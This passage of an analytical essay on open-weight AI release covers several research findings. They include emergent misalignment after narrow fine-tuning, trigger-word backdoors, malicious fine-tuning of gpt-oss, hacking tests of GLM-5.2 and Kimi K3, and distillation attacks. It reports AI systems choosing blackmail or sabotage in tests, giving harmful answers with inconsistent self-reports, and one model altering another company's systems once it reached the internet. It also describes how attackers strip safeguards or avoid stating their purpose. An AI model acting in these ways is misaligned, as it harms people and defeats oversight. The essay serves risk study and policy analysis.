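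$$\frac{5{,}400 \times 500}{14.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one token of retraining for every 5.5 million tokens of pre-training. If the examples were three times as long as that guess, the ratio would still be below one in a million. And most of the retraining was unnecessary. The model showed no significant misalignment at step 8, after 1,024 examples, but deteriorated sharply soon afterwards.

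The ratio of costs is roughly the same, because processing a token takes about the same order of computing power in both kinds of training. If pre-training a model cost $100 million, fine-tuning it at the same price per token would cost about $18. Real fine-tuning is less efficient, and a model with 671 billion parameters needs an expensive server just to hold it, but even at a hundred times the price it would cost $1,800. The data is free, since Betley and colleagues have published theirs.

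This change takes far less money and skill than building such a model from nothing, and those are the measures that matter for deliberate misuse. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the fine-tuning method most of these researchers used, leaves the original weights alone and trains a comparatively small set of additional ones, grouped into adapters. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a single adapter of the simplest possible kind was enough to produce the effect.

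So the first premise holds, at least for large models and potent datasets, if "harmful" means "gives harmful answers noticeably often". Whether it holds for Omohundro's sense of "harmful" depends on what has changed inside the model.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The most popular explanation is that the model has already learned to imitate bad characters before anyone fine-tunes it. A model that learns to predict human writing has to predict malicious and reckless writers as well as kind ones. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant but doesn't erase what it learned about the others. On this account, a few thousand examples of quiet sabotage shift the model towards imitating a malicious or reckless writer, and the shift shows up on every topic because someone who is reckless about code is reckless about other things too.

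Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For every token, each layer of this model produces a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations. Nadaf fed the model the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the reply were identical, so any difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four unrelated fields, including code, and found that the differences pointed in largely the same few directions, with 657 times the overlap expected from random directions. These shared directions are the "persona subspace" of the title, and he extracted and saved them before training anything.

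He could then remove them or add them. If *h* is a list of activations, *V* a matrix whose columns are the persona directions, *v* a direction from that subspace and *α* a dose, the two operations are, in simplified form,

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The operation on the left deletes the part of the activations that lies along the persona directions. When Nadaf applied it throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf applied the operation on the right to the original model, with no fine-tuning. As its strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent, while a random direction of equal strength produced none.

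This is good evidence that the model already had a route to bad behaviour, but it comes from one fairly small model. Deleting the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent any bad character rather than the link between one bad habit and the rest. When a model was already misaligned, deleting the directions while it wrote its answers removed only about a third of the misalignment. In his own comparison, insecure code produced fewer misaligned answers (1.8 to 5.2 per cent) than the openly requested version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent), the opposite of the expected result. The difference in intent was visible only in the first adjustment of the weights, where it was consistent but small.

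*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used a different technique and found something similar in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those associated with the assistant's identity. Adjusting single features could push an aligned model to misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal.

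They also found a limit that the persona explanation doesn't obviously predict. Human-written documents with the relevant content did not reliably make a model misaligned, but question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with human answers from an online chemistry forum. Both the worst-rated and the best-rated answers produced broad misalignment, though the best-rated produced less. Good chemistry answers hardly suggest a malicious author. Some of the damage may come from new training overwriting the model's earlier safety training, which Zhang and colleagues consider possible, but Domingues and colleagues report almost no misalignment in their controls, which suggests that this is usually a minor part.

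If the persona account is even roughly right, publishing a well-behaved model's weights also publishes the badly behaved characters that the developer trained it not to play. Developers do not yet have a good way to remove those characters before release. When Nadaf edited the persona directions out of a model's weights, the same amount of retraining as before brought the bad behaviour back, and about 97 per cent of the structure had re-formed in the space he had cleared. He tested only one mathematical form of the edit, so a better one may exist.

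### A different goal or a different manner of speaking

An agent that maximises −*U* would choose the worst available action every time, but most answers from emergently misaligned models are fine. The same question can get a kind reply on one attempt and a murderous one on the next. In Schreiber and Goldstein's rerun with GPT-4o, the model trained on insecure code scored 32 points lower on alignment than the one trained on secure code when asked about its wish, but only 2 points lower when asked about the unwanted husband. Betley and colleagues could raise the misalignment rate by asking for the answer as Python code, which resembles the training data, though a goal shouldn't depend on formatting. They describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed".

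The models' self-reports are no more consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six datasets, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or of a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice picked the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice picked the aligned description every time. Yet for 65, 92 and 97 per cent of questions respectively, at least one of ten answers from those three versions was harmful. The insecure-code version also picked its harmful answers as its own only 14 per cent of the time.

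In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give a reason to think that these models are doing more than playing a villain. They trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model asserted what those people would have believed, but its probe score for the outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version, the score for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

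The models' behaviour changed along with the probe's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted a false claim into each model's previous answer, then objected that many experts disagreed. The role-playing model stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time, and the misaligned model 56 per cent. The misaligned model also relied on such claims in later reasoning 82 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the role-playing model. These comparisons aren't perfectly fair, since outdated science and atrocity denial are very different kinds of falsehood. The probe may also respond to how likely a sentence is to appear in text rather than to anything like belief. Still, a change of tone alone shouldn't have changed the probe's readings so much.

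What a model says may also be a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, collected its descriptions of itself, and fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on those descriptions. The copies became misaligned mainly in tasks where they acted as agents and showed comparatively little misalignment in conversation, so a developer who only interviewed them would miss most of the problem.

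The evidence fits a changed disposition better than a new goal or the model putting on an act. The model has become more inclined to harm people across many topics, and part of its internal picture of the world has changed too, but these experiments don't show it pursuing a single goal through many steps, as Omohundro's murderous system would. This weakens the original argument for withholding, in which a small edit produces an equally competent agent with the opposite goal.

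A low rate of harmful answers doesn't make a retrained model safe. If a model gave a harmful answer 6 per cent of the time, independently, the chance of at least one in 20 answers would be about 71 per cent. Betley and colleagues made models that misbehave only when a particular word appears in the request. Somebody could distribute such a modified open-weight model, and it would pass any test that didn't include the word. But the researchers caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

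### Preventing the effect, and retraining for the better

People who fine-tune a model in good faith can often avoid misalignment by stopping sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than a matching model trained on secure code. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by that point. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the model they followed kept improving at the task after misalignment had set in. The two findings are compatible if the user will give up the last few per cent. However, a model that is not significantly worse may still be somewhat worse. The method also failed with medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and no model reached 90 per cent of the task without it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment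 generally grew as a model fitted its training data more closely. Varying the training schedule did not produce a model that had learned the data equally well and behaved better.

Early stopping requires access to intermediate copies of the model, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished one. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein therefore made each weight adjustment much smaller instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues also report that, in work by others, insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up at least 75 per cent of the training data, and a short course of training on harmless examples afterwards reduced the misalignment considerably.

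All of these remedies depend on the cooperation of whoever does the training, so they prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse. Withholding the weights doesn't fully prevent either. Researchers made GPT-4o misaligned through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, even though its weights were withheld. OpenAI could read their training examples and refuse them, but Betley and colleagues warn that screening may be difficult when the data needn't contain the behaviour it causes. To rule this out, a developer would have to withhold fine-tuning as well as the weights, as Schreiber and Goldstein say Anthropic and Google did.

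Small amounts of training can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault that Anthropic had found in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research, it chose the unethical way 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 30 million tokens of very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and using 85 million tokens of such data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

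They then matched that last result with just 3 million tokens of different training data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. That is roughly as much text as the insecure-code training used in the estimate above. The advice-trained model also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on scenarios that resembled the test had raised the test score without improving behavior elsewhere to match. A developer who retrains a model on scenarios like those in its release tests may therefore end up with a model that passes them but is not much safer.

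Retraining a model to behave well seems to take more care than retraining it to behave badly. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for it. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as before any of this training. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning in their experiments. But that was Anthropic's own training, meant to keep the model well behaved, and a much easier test than retraining by an outsider with a copy of the weights and a few thousand bad examples.

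## Testing what others could make of a released model

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model as a malicious outsider would and measure how dangerous it becomes. Developers of open-weight models had tended to report how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. That is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because people with the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI instead tried to make its own model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

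### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, and the team concentrated on the larger. They imagined attackers with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could alter the model but could not afford to build one like it from scratch. Such attackers therefore gain the most from a published design.

The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate almost to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, using the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. The biology training used specialist questions and a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. OpenAI also tracks whether its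 models could improve themselves, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it to one.

Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the team mostly used harmless substitute tasks, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

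OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too. To estimate what the release would add, the team also compared gpt-oss in biology with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
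|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
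| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

On the test with long answers, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20 per cent. Testing only the released version can therefore be misleading about what others could make of the model. In debugging lab procedures, though, the retrained version remained below the experts, even after the team had built extra training data for that skill.

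The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

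Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and that its hacking ability was well below the High level. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI did not release the maliciously trained versions.

The decision looks reasonable on this evidence, but for different reasons in the two domains. The team did not compare gpt-oss with other open models at hacking, so the case there rests only on its low ability. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open model they tested. They still called the added risk minimal, partly because the rival models had not had the same hostile retraining, which would presumably have improved them too. The retrained gpt-oss may also have been only slightly below High in biology, since OpenAI was already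 treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that domain. SecureBio took part in some of the testing, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision about its own product.

### What a test before release can miss

A score after malicious fine-tuning is only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and patchy, with no examples of real, unreported software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, but other researchers have had better results with software that lets a model track its progress and delegate parts of a task. More pre-training might also have restored some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

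An attacker can also wait for better techniques, since published weights remain available indefinitely. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then improved the model's coding and its work as an agent by fine-tuning alone, and named the result GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the new version was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. A year earlier, OpenAI's team had found that fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. An outsider would have lacked some of Z.ai's data and experience, but could have started from the same published weights.

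Test scores also leave out the cost of running a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a simulated attack that can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of that length at about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. For attacks that allow many attempts, a cheap and slightly weaker model may add more danger than its average score suggests.

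Most of these tests also don't measure what a skilled person could do with a model's unfinished work. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 failed some challenges but still managed to run its own code on the target or reach an internal network. These attempts count as failures when the model is tested alone, but an experienced hacker might be able to complete the attack.

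### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, so the assessment could warn defenders but not affect the release.

One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for intermediate steps. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Mythos Preview's hacking ability had helped prompt international warnings that April.

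Evaluators' findings on how readily GLM-5.2 refuses appear to conflict. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. But GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (wording designed to get around refusals). It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

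The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds more to the stated purpose than to the work itself. This is a weak safeguard because attackers don't have to state their purpose. It is also hard to strengthen without obstructing defenders, who build the same attacks to find out which flaws matter.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy, so this is evidence about how readily the model answers such questions rather than how well.

 

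On 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2's release, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

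The institutes also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 may understate the improvement.

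Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, one success is weak evidence for any rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it instructions and initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot later published the weights.

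### Whether removable safeguards make testing pointless

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the American government's voluntary safety reviews to cover open-weight models, which they apparently exclude. He rejects the argument, made by some people, that testing these models is pointless because criminals will use a modified version that nobody tested. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, made a more limited claim when he told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

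MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning services or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is true, but it supports including safeguards more than it supports testing. The reply also understates a difference between closed and released models, since the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the user.

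Testers can remove a model's safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues provide software for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They measured dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and hacking before and after removing the safeguards from two families of open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with model size. Testing only the released version therefore becomes more misleading as models grow, which is a reason to change the tests rather than abandon them.

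Testing a modified version also distinguishes whether a model will answer a dangerous request from whether its answer would enable someone to act on it. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and that the model answered. The answer shows that the refusals were gone, but not that a novice could have carried out the instructions. Malicious fine-tuning is an attempt to measure whether a novice could do so.

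Tests of the unmodified model are still useful for assessing the risk of accidents, because most people will run it more or less as they received it. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems even though nobody had tampered with its safeguards. MacCarthy saw no reason to test a successor less rigorously just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

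Such testing is difficult in practice because outside testers need the weights before the public gets them, as well as time and money for the retraining. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but did not test a version without its built-in refusals, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the institutes to a selection of their tests. AISI says its results probably understate open models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

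### Marginal risk and the shifting baseline

Even an accurate test of a modified model leaves open what its score should be compared with. Marginal risk is a comparison with what would happen if the developer withheld the model. If *H* is the total harm that people do with AI, it is

$$M = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

Nobody can measure either expectation, so developers compare test scores instead. Wallace and colleagues use the term "differential harm" for the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little about an open model once it is out. In practice, the estimate is often just the new model's score minus that of the best model already available:

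$$\text{apparent gain} = s_{\text{new}} - \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

Suppose a developer has a model that scores 34 per cent on ExploitBench. In early July 2026 the best open model was GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent in the joint British and American test, so releasing the developer's model would have appeared to add 10 points. Once Kimi K3 was available, with 32 per cent, the same release would have appeared to add only 2. The result changed only because another company decided to release its model, since the developer's model is equally capable in both cases.

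A two-point difference is also too small to measure reliably. In CAISI's own report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, 2.6 points below its score in the joint test. Two measurements of the same model therefore differ by more than the new model's apparent gain.

The result depends just as much on which models count as available. Kimi K3 seems to add nothing compared with the best closed models, which got much further through the simulated network. But the institutes had switched off some of those models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers could not do. A fair baseline would include only what a malicious customer could get out of a closed model before the developer blocked the request or the account. SaferAI had difficulty finishing its tests on Claude, which suggests that this may be much less than the model's full ability.

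A lower marginal risk is a reason to worry less about a release, but small increases can add up when each developer takes the previous release as its starting point. For example, a rule might allow any release that scores less than 5 points above the best open model on ExploitBench. Starting from CAISI's figure of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, nine releases that each added 4 points would reach 57.4 per cent, slightly above Mythos Preview. Each release would comply, even though the rule would forbid a single release that added all 36 points.

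Wallace and colleagues warn of this possibility and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Open models have advanced through a series of releases by competing companies. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the best previous open models but remained behind the American leaders. GLM-5.2 then took the lead among open models, Kimi K3 overtook it at hacking within weeks, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched Kimi K3 on a general index of ability. Each release raised the baseline for the next, though not all of these steps were small, and there is no evidence here that the companies used marginal risk to justify them.

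If publishing one model makes the next developer more willing to publish a stronger one, the resulting harm is part of marginal risk and belongs in the first term of the formula for *M*, but a comparison of test scores leaves it out. Developers could try to estimate this harm, but they would be guessing at their rivals' decisions.

An absolute ceiling is easier to apply. A developer could refuse to publish any model that crosses a threshold such as High after malicious fine-tuning, however small its lead over other open models. The ceiling would stop the nine-step series at the first model to cross it, but only if every leading developer observed it. If one did not, the others would have to decide whether to keep withholding models whose equivalents anyone could download.

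## Estimating how long a withheld design stays withheld

A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself only delays the day when somebody else has one like it. The delay lasts until someone steals or leaks the weights, trains their own model on the original's answers, rebuilds the system independently, or publishes something as good, whichever happens first.

| Route | What others get | Main cost | What they miss | What slows them |
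|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak | An exact copy of the model | A break-in or a willing insider | Outside filters, training code, know-how | Security |
| Distillation | Many of its abilities | Access to the original, then fine-tuning | Breadth, some knowledge, often the safeguards | Limits on access and on visible reasoning |
| Rebuilding | A similar system | Experiments and a full training run | The original's exact behaviour | Scarce chips and know-how |
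| Another developer's release | A comparable model | Almost nothing | Whatever that developer held back | Other developers' restraint |

### Theft and leaks

A thief who copies a model's weights gets nearly everything the developer paid for in training. The thief doesn't get most of the developer's know-how, so they can run and adapt the model but would struggle to build the next one.

A connection of one gigabit per second could carry a 256-gigabyte file of model weights out of a building in about 34 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 24 days, during which somebody might notice it. An authorised person could also leak the file without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within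 about a week.

Most people in the field rate this kind of security on a scale published by RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels, each by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. They also identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
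|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Laboratories do not publish their security levels, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Nobody seems to be close to SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published only a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

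If that estimate is right, a leading laboratory can probably keep its weights from ordinary criminals but not from an intelligence service that has made stealing them a priority. A government that steals the weights has good reason to keep them secret, though, because publishing them would give them to its rivals. The weights can therefore remain unavailable to everyone else even after a state has stolen them.

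A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. It notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods, and it lists 44 ways they can get out. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Protection against the most capable states could also mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would slow the developer's own research. Someone who obtains a leaked method would still have to rebuild the model, but the method would save them time.

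### Distillation

Distillers open accounts and collect the original model's answers in bulk, so they don't need to break in either. They particularly want the reasoning that a modern model writes out before it replies, because it shows how the model solved the problem.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from resellers who spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Copying can therefore start almost as soon as a model goes on public sale.

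In a letter of 10 June seen by Reuters, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks, according to a report carried by Euronext. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba then used to fine-tune its Qwen models.

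These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and other American agencies had also accused Chinese companies, naming six in an alert two days before Anthropic's September report.

How much the copying helped is less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the February campaigns "very mixed" and DeepSeek's use quite small. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If exchanges in the other campaigns were the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 would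 have yielded only 1.2 billion tokens, but Alibaba's 151 million about 1.2 trillion.

Four billion output tokens would cost $200,000 at the price Exame gives for Anthropic's Fable, $50 per million. Even if the distiller needed many times more data, the cost would be a small fraction of that of developing a leading model. But the distiller must already have a good model to train, and the student usually ends up weaker than its teacher. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.1 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8.

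Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers care about, and a developer who wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that distillation could bring China's best models within a few months of America's, but not level with them.

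American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation as of June 2026, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune, so Anthropic had to rely largely on its own defences. By October, according to its post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic stopped reasoning data from moving between accounts, trained a two-stage filter to recognise attempts to extract it, and imposed bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests on persistent abusers. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

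Whether the true reduction is nearer 90 or 99 per cent matters a great deal. After a 90 per cent cut, a campaign the size of MiniMax's would still have yielded 10 billion tokens, more than enough to distil a model like R1. After a 99 per cent cut, it would have yielded only 1 billion, but one the size of Alibaba's would still have yielded about 12 billion. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the figures come from internal measurements and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold.

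Strong defences may at least push distillers towards older models. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Fable, found it too well protected and switched to Opus 4.6. A model that outsiders cannot use is safer still, because distillers cannot collect its answers to train a student model.

### Whether a distilled copy behaves like the original

Anthropic argued in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because distillers choose which requests to send to the original model. If they ask only about programming, its answers will include few refusals, and they can delete those before training the copy.

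But a student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. They also tried a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on its lists gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

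A short derivation helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On the same inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

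$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where *η* is the size of the step. The product cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves a little towards it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two start with different weights, because a change that creates a love of owls in one network may do nothing of the kind in the other. The experiments mostly agreed: the traits rarely passed between different base models.

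Moonshot and Alibaba have their own base models, so Kimi and Qwen probably pick up very little of Claude's character through this hidden route. They would copy its dispositions only as far as those show in the text. The risk is greater when someone distils a fine-tuned open-weight model into another copy of the same base model, because faults could pass through data that looks clean.

A developer who withholds a model's weights but sells access to it may therefore prevent exact copies but not partial ones, which have much of the original's ability and less of its good behavior. Determined criminals lose little by having only a partial copy, since they could have stripped the safeguards from an exact one anyway. Ordinary users of a partial copy may be worse off than they would be with an exact one.

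### Rebuilding, and the value of knowing that it works

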